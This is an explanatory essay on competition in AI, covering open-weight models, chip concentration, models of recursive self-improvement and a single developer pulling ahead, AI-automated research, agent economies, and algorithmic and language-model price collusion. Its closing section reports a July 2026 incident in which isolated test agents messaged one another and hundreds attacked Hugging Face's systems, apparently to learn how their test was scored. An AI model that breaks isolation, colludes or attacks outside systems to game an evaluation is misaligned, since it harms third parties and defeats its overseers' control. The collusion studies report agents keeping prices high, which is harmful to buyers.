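The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. One developer can pay the large cost of training, and many firms can then compete to sell access to the model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies running models for customers by late 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models.

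The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. NeuronFeed, summarising a 2026 report by the software organisation Mozilla, says the leading open model, Kimi K3, scored 57 on a combined index of AI tests, compared with 61 for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the gap may have changed. *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, an essay by an economic historian, argues that a lag like this makes monopoly unlikely. Customers willing to wait some months can get the technology for free, and the chips to run it keep getting cheaper. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, the computing power of a $10,000 chip today will cost about $300 in ten years.

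This limits prices, because a closed developer can charge extra only for its advantage over the free alternative. The value of that advantage depends on the job, and in translation it may be nothing. Small differences between models matter more in long tasks. If an agent gets 2 percent of steps wrong instead of 1 percent, its chance of finishing the 50-step loan application described earlier without a mistake falls from 61 to 36 percent. A shift from workflows to agents could therefore help the leading developers.

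By one measure, open models have spread quickly. They handled less than 30 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in 2025, and in June 2026 the investor Tunguz put their share at 69 percent of the tokens he could classify. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports a rise from 11 percent in April to 62 percent on 22 August at a similar service run by Vercel. Constellation warns against treating one service as the whole market.

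A share of tokens is not a share of money. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of similar ability. If that discount applied to all the tokens in Tunguz's figure, open models would earn

(0.69 × 0.1) / (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.31 × 1) = 18 percent

of the spending. So open models could do most of the work while closed developers kept most of the revenue.

The essay's case also depends on someone continuing to train new open models, which still takes a data centre. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in adoption and performance in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) analyses 2.2 billion downloads and describes a sharp fall in the share going to Google, Meta and OpenAI. It suggests that the market may be consolidating again around the Chinese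 model families DeepSeek and Qwen. A developer that stops publishing can't take back the models people already have, but if all the leading open developers stopped, the lag would grow from months to years.

### Chips and data centres

Suppliers of computing power are more concentrated than model developers. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, in 2023. That share alone adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market in the same year. These figures are old, but Küsters and Kullas, of the think tank cep, wrote in 2026 that Nvidia's dominance had increased since early 2024 despite Google's rival chips.

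Entry is becoming more expensive too. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Much of this pays for data centres that also run other companies' models, so not all of it is a cost of becoming a developer. But spending on this scale helps explain why independent developers rent their computers from much larger firms.

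Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public illustrates such dependence. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that the company had revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter. That rate, $68 billion a year, is close to the annualised figure reported for OpenAI, so at least two independent developers have become very large. But Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). That is about four years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. All three companies resell Anthropic's models, and Google also competes with them. Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check* reports that the filing lists reliance on a few cloud companies and suppliers as a risk.

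Competition authorities worry most about links like these. The OECD calls the model market "highly oligopolistic" but contested, and sees more lasting risks where one company controls several stages of supply. Such a company could, for example, favour its own models in its cloud or bundle them with office software that customers already use. Korinek, an economist, and his co-author had also warned that integration between stages and economies of scale might together concentrate a market that was then fiercely competitive. InfoCom's *Ο BEREC εντοπίζει κινδύνους για το ανοιχτό διαδίκτυο από την AI* (2026) reports that a draft report by the European Union's telecoms regulators also finds that model developers still compete, while a few companies control infrastructure and distribution.

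Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website for sharing free, open models. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Department of Justice is asking whether the deal could tie developers to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to rival hardware. If it breaks that promise, developers could still choose among many models but might have fewer chips to run them on.

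The industry is less worried. *Generative AI* (2026), a report that the trade association CCIA commissioned from the consultancy RBB Economics, finds the evidence "consistent with effective competition". It cites falling prices, frequent changes of leader, and start-ups that earn most of the new revenue from AI applications. The first two match what the OECD and Demirer and colleagues found. But all three concern models and applications, and chips can be expensive even when models are cheap.

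### Electricity, cloud computing or ordinary software?

The table compares the supply of AI models with three older industries.

| | Electricity generation, 1920s | Cloud computing | Ordinary software | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A large power station and a network | Data centres worth billions | A team of programmers | Very expensive training, usually in rented data centres |
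| Cost of serving another customer | Fuel and equipment | Computers and power | Almost nothing | Computers and power |
| Changing supplier | Usually impossible without moving or generating one's own power | Slow and expensive | Varies with the product | Technically easy, but needs new tests |
| Main alternative | The factory's own generator | The firm's own servers | Free or rival programs | Free models, somewhat behind |

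Electricity is the weakest analogy for AI models. Power came over local wires, so customers could not switch utilities, and every utility sold the same product. But a bank in Madrid can use a model that runs in Oregon, compare it with five others, and prefer one for contracts and another for code.

Applications built on models resemble ordinary software more than the models themselves do. A small team can still enter the applications market and find a niche, but models are very expensive to train and use computing power for every answer.

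The supply of models now looks most like cloud computing. A few large firms have most of the business, and they compete seriously on price and quality. Customers can leave, but most stay with one supplier at a time. Model developers overtake one another far more often than cloud companies do, and unlike cloud companies, they face a free substitute that is nearly as good. Both differences make them less powerful than their market shares suggest. Nvidia has less of both problems, so chips come closest to having a single supplier for the whole economy.

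On this evidence, a few firms could supply most of the general models that businesses use, and in 2025 they already did. One firm could supply nearly all of them only if its rivals could no longer catch up within months and the free models fell far enough behind that ordinary businesses noticed.

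## Could one AI developer pull far ahead by automating its own research?

Rivals might no longer catch up within months if the leading developer's AI took over its research. Each model would help build a better one, which would help build the next one sooner. People have also used older technologies to improve those same technologies. Machinists use machine tools to make better ones, and engineers design chips on computers. But people still had to come up with the ideas, and it takes more than twenty years to raise and train a researcher, whereas a company could copy a good enough AI researcher in minutes.

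The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

### One project against the world

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, debated whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world in this way.

Yudkowsky thought it could. He compared an AI that improves itself to a pile of uranium, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. A project might likewise look unremarkable until its AI was just good enough for each improvement to lead to more, and then gain an overwhelming lead in weeks or even hours. Yudkowsky also argued from evolution that a modest change in a brain can have enormous effects. Human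 brains are about three times as large as chimpanzees' and work in much the same way, but only humans have built rockets.

In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson called Yudkowsky's scenario possible but thought many people overestimated its probability. He thinks progress is rarely lumpy, and said that even a big idea usually needs many small ones to make it work. For example, the performance of the best available locomotive has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He also cited research that traces human language and culture to several modest changes in the brain rather than a new design. In the original debate, he had argued that farming and industry each sped up world economic growth, but that trade and imitation spread the gains, so no single village or factory left everyone else behind.

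The comparison with chimpanzees supports both sides. A small advantage in ability can matter a great deal, but nobody builds a rocket alone, and much of the human advantage came from sharing what people learned. Hanson's forecasts have held up less well than his economics. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which few forecasters would say now. But his objection to a single winner depends on whether other people can buy or copy the improvements, not on when human-level AI arrives.

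### Research without a machine that rewrites itself

In Drexler's scheme, separate services together automate AI research, so no single machine has to improve itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly models a whole research system instead of an isolated agent. In its model, the feedback depends on how much of each gain survives the development process and how long that gain takes to speed up research. For instance, an AI model that writes training code twice as fast doesn't speed up the next project until the company has tested it and its researchers have started using it.

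Drexler's research services are a better description of how developers work today than Yudkowsky's single machine. But they only describe where the improvement happens. One company could own all of these services and outgrow its rivals, even if none of its programs ever rewrote itself.

### When does faster research keep getting faster?

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. New ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. A simple version of their model has two quantities. Software efficiency, *A*, doubles when a developer can reach the same level of ability with half the computing power. Research effort, *R*, combines everything that goes into finding such improvements. Then

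growth rate of *A* = *R*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *λ* measures how strongly growth responds to research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the effort raises growth by 52 percent. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If *β* is 0.5 and effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* lowers growth by 29 percent. A developer that relies on people must therefore keep hiring just to maintain its pace. Cunningham and colleagues report the same pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors.

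Now let AI do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever *A* doubles, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in step with *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* in the formula gives

growth rate of *A* = *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by about 7 percent (a factor of 2^0.1). With *λ* = 0.35 and the same *β*, each doubling lowers it by about 10 percent (a factor of 2^−0.15). The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

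| Doublings so far | Time to the next doubling if *λ* = 0.6 | Time to the next doubling if *λ* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 8.5 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 6 months | 34 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take about seven and a half years if *λ* is 0.6, and almost 17 years if it is 0.35.

With the higher value, each doubling of *A* takes less time than the last, and *A* becomes infinite after about 15 years. Since nothing real becomes infinite, the formula must stop applying before then. But even this "explosion" is quite slow, because *A* has to double ten times for the pace of research to double once. To get an overwhelming lead within weeks, as Yudkowsky imagined, *λ* would have to be much further above *β*, or research would have to be moving very fast already.

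### Experiments need chips too

The calculation assumes that a developer with twice as many AI researchers gets twice the research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other training, and 10 percent went into the final training of models it released.

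Suppose research effort depends equally on thinking and experiments:

*R* = √(thinking × experiments)

If the number of experiments is fixed, doubling the amount of thinking raises *R* by only 41 percent. A *λ* of 0.6 then has the same effect as a *λ* of 0.3, and growth slows by 13 percent with each doubling of *A* instead of speeding up. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, extra AI researchers don't speed up research unless there are more chips to run experiments on.

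OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains some evidence that chips are already scarce. In August the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. Within a week, training and experiments with other models were using about 85 percent of the freed computing power, which suggests that researchers had plenty of other work waiting.

More efficient software reduces the computing power that some experiments need, so a developer can run more of them on the same chips. This helps most with ideas that researchers can test on small models. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many past improvements worked better in large models. If so, a developer that stopped buying chips would gradually run out of useful improvements. However, developers may have found such improvements because they expected to have more chips and so had little reason to look for other kinds. One attempt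 to estimate how easily extra researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. The remaining work would then limit the total gain, as it did with software releases. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary acceleration a "growth spurt."

A developer can relieve these limits by using its revenue to buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this second loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simulation, automating all software research and just 5 percent of research in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as task automation advanced quickly enough.

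The simulation gives reason not to assume that a shortage of chips will stop the process. But money can't always buy computing power quickly. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to *The Economist* as cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

### What the developers have measured

Anthropic rates its own research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The company estimated these shares from Slack messages and other internal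 records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

OpenAI's figures also show people using agents heavily but still directing them. By mid-August, its research staff were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

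AI may be getting better at some of the work that people still do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20 percent of the time on one test, and that fifteen months later they had almost fully solved it. Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

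None of these figures measures how much faster research is moving, because the remaining tasks can still limit the overall pace. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making research significantly faster. But the company did not yet believe that it was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

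A newer study by METR found a speed-up close to that level. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, not to faster growth in computing power. The two results are compatible because Anthropic compared its pace with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with Anthropic's earlier pace.

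METR's estimate could be too high, because it relies on tasks that are easy to check and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also have to trust METR more than usual, because Anthropic gave it internal data and access to staff but removed from the public version most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

A faster pace does not necessarily mean that progress can keep accelerating by itself. AI developers have also been adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would still speed up if these stopped growing. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three numbers:

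return to research effort × gain in effort per index point × index points gained from better software

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is greater than 1. They estimate the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Better software adds about 6.5 index points each time efficiency rises 2.7-fold. For progress to accelerate by itself, each point would therefore have to increase research effort by at least 15 percent (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

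The actual gain appears to be smaller. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By the time models scored 16 points higher, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is 9 percent per point, so the product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.58. In the simple model, *R* would rise by only 0.58 percent for each 1 percent rise in *A*. A *λ* of 0.6 would then have the same effect as a *λ* of 0.35, and growth would slow as in the last column of the table.

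The engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questions such staff surveys. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest models may add more per point. Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

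*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that nearly all the current evidence comes from what companies choose to publish. It concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Better measurements would help, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking, among other things, the share of research spending that goes to capital, including chips.

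### Automating research or automating everything else

Even if AI research sped up dramatically, the economy might not grow much faster. In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy. They estimated that research spending had driven only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour since 1988. If output per hour grows by 2 percent a year, research contributes about 0.4 percentage points, and doubling its contribution would raise growth only to 2.4 percent. They also argued that research involves so many kinds of work that an AI able to do all of it could do many other jobs too.

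Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar gap by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at making training software more efficient, because a computer can check the result, without getting much better at negotiating a lease or treating a patient. Software efficiency would then accelerate without an acceleration in economic output.

Both points limit how much the economy would gain from automated AI research, but they do not rule out one developer getting far ahead. A developer could get ahead through research and then earn most of its money by automating other companies' work.

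Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, goes further and models an economy in which computers could do every kind of valuable work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). He calls work "bottleneck" if it has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy, and "supplementary" if it does not, such as live entertainment. As computing power grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. In the long run, output grows at the same rate as computing power.

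If AI also does the science, growth is higher:

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1/*β*)

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in science as a whole. If *β* is 2 and computing power grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by 15 percent a year. That is extremely fast by historical standards, but the growth is steady, with no singularity. Wages stay positive, but nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power.

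Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, reaches this calm result partly because of his assumptions. In his model, the computing power needed for each task can only fall to a fixed minimum, so software cannot improve forever. He also takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas Davidson and colleagues let a richer economy buy more of it. His model is useful for thinking about an economy that already has AGI, but of little use for thinking about a race to build it.

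### Would the lead grow or spread?

Faster research can make a lead matter more without making it last longer. If two developers improve along the same path and one is six months behind, then

leader's efficiency ÷ follower's efficiency = 2^(lag / doubling time)

A developer with a six-month lead is 1.4 times as efficient as its follower if efficiency doubles every year, 4 times as efficient if it doubles every three months, and 64 times as efficient if it doubles every month. As growth speeds up, the same six-month lead may become enough for the leader to take most of the customers. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. If growth slows instead, the efficiency gap shrinks.

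The lag itself could lengthen if the leader kept its best model for its own research instead of selling it, because rivals would then have to do their research with weaker AI. This is the modern version of Yudkowsky's scenario, and it requires secrecy as well as strong feedback.

Developers do value secrecy. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's study partly by saying that details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern fits Hanson's view that improvements spread, since Anthropic would have less reason to hide methods that only it could use. Improvements can also spread when researchers change jobs or when rivals study a model's answers.

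At least two developers are now automating their research, and neither has pulled far ahead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found the four leading companies nearly level in March, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the top place on one index recently changed hands again. These rankings cover only released models, so they would miss a large lead that a company held in unreleased ones.

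A shortage of chips would also make it harder for one developer to pull far ahead. If progress depends on experiments, better software gives the leader less of an advantage, and the leader has to compete with its rivals for computing power. But if its revenue grew much faster than theirs, it could outbid them.

How quickly rivals copy improvements would matter even more if research sped up. If software efficiency doubled every three months and rivals copied each improvement after one month, the leader's software would be only 26 percent more efficient than theirs. If copying took a year, it would be 16 times as efficient.

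## Would many AI agents behave like a market or like one actor?

As long as rivals can copy the leader's improvements, no single AI system is likely to run the economy. Agents could still do much of the buying, selling and negotiating for millions of people and firms with none of them in charge, just as people do in markets today. But people differ from one another and tire of haggling, while thousands of agents may be tireless copies of one model. An economy of agents could work like an ordinary market, or the agents could act together so closely that they amount to one huge buyer or seller.

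### What firms make and what they buy

In 1937, the economist Ronald Coase argued that a firm does work itself when the transaction costs of buying it from others are higher than the savings. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents may soon compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance very cheaply, which would change what firms do for themselves.

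Suppose a lender spends $3 on each identity check it does itself. An outside company charges $2 a check, but finding that company, negotiating a contract and auditing its work costs $50,000 a year. If the lender needs 20,000 checks a year, that adds $2.50 to each, for a total of $4.50, so it keeps doing the checks itself. If AI agents cut the $50,000 to $10,000, the total falls to $2.50 and the lender would save money by outsourcing. If many firms made changes like this, they would become smaller and trade more with one another.

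But agents can also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a firm. If $1 of the lender's $3 pays for supervision, and agents cut that to 20 cents, its own checks cost $2.20 and it should keep doing them. Hadfield and Koh emphasise this effect, arguing that some limits on firm size are human ones, such as slow communication and a dislike of work, and that a firm can copy what one agent learns to all its others. In one model they cite, falling costs of organisation suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms active in many industries. So cheap agents could leave a market with more participants or with far fewer, depending on whether the cost of trading between firms or of coordinating work inside them falls faster.

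Shahidi and colleagues expect people to adopt AI agents first in markets where they already use human agents or matching websites, such as property and recruitment. They also expect some tasks to be easier to delegate than others. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the light and many other things that are hard to put into an instruction.

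A market can also work worse when agents make it easier to take part. Suppose 1,000 people are applying for 1,000 jobs. If each person sends ten applications, each job gets about ten. If agents send 300 for each person, each job gets about 300, and employers have more trouble telling who really wants it. Each applicant has a good reason to use an agent, even though the market works worse when they all do. One remedy is to charge a small fee. For example, the Internet company Cloudflare has introduced a way for website owners to charge agents that read their pages.

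Sellers may also respond to well-informed agents by making prices harder to compare. Many economists predicted that easy searching on the Internet would eliminate price differences, but it largely did not.

### Mistakes that do not cancel out

The mathematical case for markets rests partly on the first welfare theorem, which gives conditions under which trade leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. These conditions include that buyers choose what they prefer and that nobody is large enough to move prices alone. Hadfield and Koh ask what happens to such results when AI agents do the choosing and their goals come partly from commercial training.

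An agent with slightly wrong goals may buy its user the wrong washing machine. If many agents make the same mistake, prices also stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh say this wider harm does not occur if each buyer has little effect on prices and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero.

Suppose 10,000 agents each misjudge by about $50 how much their users would pay for a quieter machine. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average is

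$50 / √10,000 = $0.50

and manufacturers get an accurate signal. If the agents are copies that all overestimate by $50, the average is wrong by the full $50, however many agents there are. Manufacturers then make too many quiet machines. The theorem needs more than a large number of buyers, and copies can fail to meet its conditions even when every user owns a separate agent.

An agent's mistakes can help the people it works for. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which agents that depart from their users' preferences lead sellers to lower their prices, which can leave users better off overall.

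Bargaining poses another problem, because owners may be able to choose their agents' preferences. Suppose a used car is worth $7,000 to its seller and $9,000 to a buyer. Any price in between benefits both. An owner does better with an agent that is less eager to settle, but if both agents insist on at least $1,500 of the $2,000 gain, there is no deal. Human negotiators might still reach one because one of them gets bored or wants to go home.

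### Open networks and walled gardens

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish customers' own agents from agents that a platform lends them. A customer's own agent can compare several shops, though each shop may restrict what it can access. A platform's agent has better access to the platform's data, but the platform can design it to favour its own offers. One of the researchers works for Amazon, which has an interest in which kind of agent customers use.

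In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild expects customers' own agents to become the norm and to deal directly with agents that represent businesses. Today's customer agents mostly click through websites designed for people, and many businesses are trying to block them. Rothschild contrasts an open web of agents with "walled gardens", in which a platform restricts which agents can communicate. Such restrictions would keep switching difficult and help platforms keep their customers. The restrictions also reduce risk, so an open web would need other ways to establish trust, quality and safety.

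Whether agents meet on an open network or in a walled garden affects who can direct them. On an open network, any lender's agent can approach a shopper's agent and undercut a rival. In a walled garden, the company that runs it decides which lenders the shopper's agent can contact and in what order. Thousands of agents with different owners would then depend on that company's rules, and a change in its ranking could redirect most of them in a day.

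### Economies built for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, classifies agent economies by whether people designed them and how easily events inside them affect the human economy. The examples in this table are invented.

| | Separate from the human economy | Connected to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A regulator tests lending agents in a market that uses play money | Agents trade real loans on a licensed exchange with limits on each trade |
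| Unplanned | Agents swap computing credits that nobody accepts elsewhere | Lenders' agents start trading loans through ordinary bank accounts |

Tomašev and colleagues think that without deliberate action, an unplanned and highly connected agent economy will emerge. No single firm could prevent this, because the connections depend on what everyone else does. They would prefer that people design markets to be easier to steer.

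In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One assistant gives way in return for a payment in a special currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Giving every user the same amount of this currency would equalise their purchasing power but not their agents' skill. Tomašev and colleagues cite an early study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Small advantages could add up over many negotiations. If a better agent saves its owner 20 cents on each of 10,000 deals a year, the owner gains $2,000.

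### General intelligence as a patchwork

Agents that share work may be able to do things that none of them could do alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that general intelligence may first appear in a "patchwork" of limited agents with complementary skills rather than in a single system.

In the paper's example, an agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce a financial analysis, although the paper assumes that no member could do so alone.

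The example already looks dated, because one capable agent with a search engine and a tool for running code can now do all four jobs. The paper's economic argument has held up better. The argument is that the best models cost too much for most tasks, so firms will use cheaper ones that are good enough, along with software that sends each task to a suitable agent. The OpenRouter data described earlier fit this, since most of the usage was of models well below the best. But a patchwork of cheaper, specialised agents can be economical without being generally intelligent.

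The agent that commissions the work is also in charge of the report, so the group is more like a small firm than a market. Tomašev and colleagues also allow for patchworks with no coordinator, in which agents find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack. They expect the cost of connecting agents to determine how densely connected such a network becomes. Common standards could bring that cost close to zero, and a better program for distributing tasks could make an existing network much more capable very quickly.

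People might not notice when this happened, because there would be no new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can do alone, and whether stable clusters form among the agents that communicate most. A patchwork could include people, if agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

A group can be very capable without having a common aim. A city's shops feed a million people without any joint plan, while competing for customers. Large numbers of agents can likewise be in contact without working together. In *Into the mist* (February 2026), Clark described Moltbook, a social network where tens of thousands of AI agents posted messages to one another. They discussed security flaws, what popular posts had in common and treating Claude as a god, and some promoted cryptocurrency scams. Clark compared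 the site to the Wright brothers' first flight and wondered whether agents would later use such places to coordinate on a large scale. But he saw mostly conversation, and people had set up the agents and could tell them what to post.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Economists have studied joint action most closely in pricing, where they can calculate the outcomes under competition and monopoly and compare results with them. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put learning programs in charge of rival firms in a simulated market. In every round, each program set a price, customers divided their purchases among the sellers, and each program learned its own profit. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not send messages.

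The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one keeps a table with a row for every combination of recent prices and a column for every price it could charge next. An entry estimates how much profit, now and later, will follow from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program corrects the entry it used:

new entry = (1 − *α*) × old entry + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best entry in the next row)

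Here *α* is how fast the program learns and *δ* is the weight it gives to the future. If the old entry is 100, *α* is 0.1, the profit is 8, *δ* is 0.95 and the best entry in the next row is 110, the new entry is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.95 × 110) = 101.25. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes tries another at random, less often as time goes on.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain, which compares the sellers' average profit with two benchmarks:

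profit gain = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means full competition, and 1 means the sellers earn as much as they would under a single owner. If the competitive profit is 10, the monopoly profit is 20 and the observed profit is 18, the profit gain is (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8, so the sellers have captured 80 percent of the extra profit they could earn by acting as one firm.

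The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. In a typical case with two sellers, the profit gain was about 0.85, and with four it was still 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, so prices were not high merely because they had failed to discover that undercutting a rival can be profitable.

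The punishment works because the programs give weight to earnings in later rounds. Suppose a seller that earns 18 a round can earn 25 once by undercutting its rival, after which both earn only 10 for three rounds. It gains 7 now and loses 8 in each of those three rounds. Undercutting is unprofitable with *δ* = 0.95, because the later losses are worth 8 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³), or about 21.7, but profitable with *δ* = 0.3, because they are worth only about 3.3.

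The programs typically needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is more than 2,000 years at one price a day. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but rivals' programs would then have trained against different opponents. Hadfield and Koh also cite research suggesting that some programs end up with high prices because they stop experimenting too soon. In those cases, better learning might restore competition.

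Some evidence also comes from real markets. A study of German petrol stations, which Hadfield and Koh cite, found that pricing software raised profit margins only at stations with nearby competitors. Where there were two stations, margins rose only if both used it. This suggests that the software weakened competition rather than merely cutting costs. But the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in the stations' pricing behavior.

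### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need such long training in a particular market, because they start with broad general knowledge about business. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that the models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without instructions to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning collusion that no one designed the algorithms to produce.

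Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in the instructions substantially changed how high prices went, and that concern about starting a price war was part of the reason. A manager could therefore raise prices by accident if she tries ten versions of an instruction and keeps the most profitable, which may be the one that makes her agent least willing to undercut its rivals.

But collusion between agents can break down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three patient language-model agents raised prices by 36 percent, while four raised them by 11 percent and five by only 3 percent. Agents that gave little weight to the future priced competitively, as in the calculation above. Collusion also failed when language models competed against Q-learning programs, which could not interpret the language models' attempts to cooperate through prices. But that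 test lasted only 1,000 rounds, which is short for programs that learn as slowly as Calvano's did.

Sellers may also use language models from different developers, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies this kind of market. Different models might be worse at interpreting one another's prices than copies of the same model. But developers train them on much of the same writing, including economics textbooks, so a regulator cannot assume that using different models will keep prices competitive.

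### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. They published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

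About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They apparently did this to understand how the program that scored their test worked.

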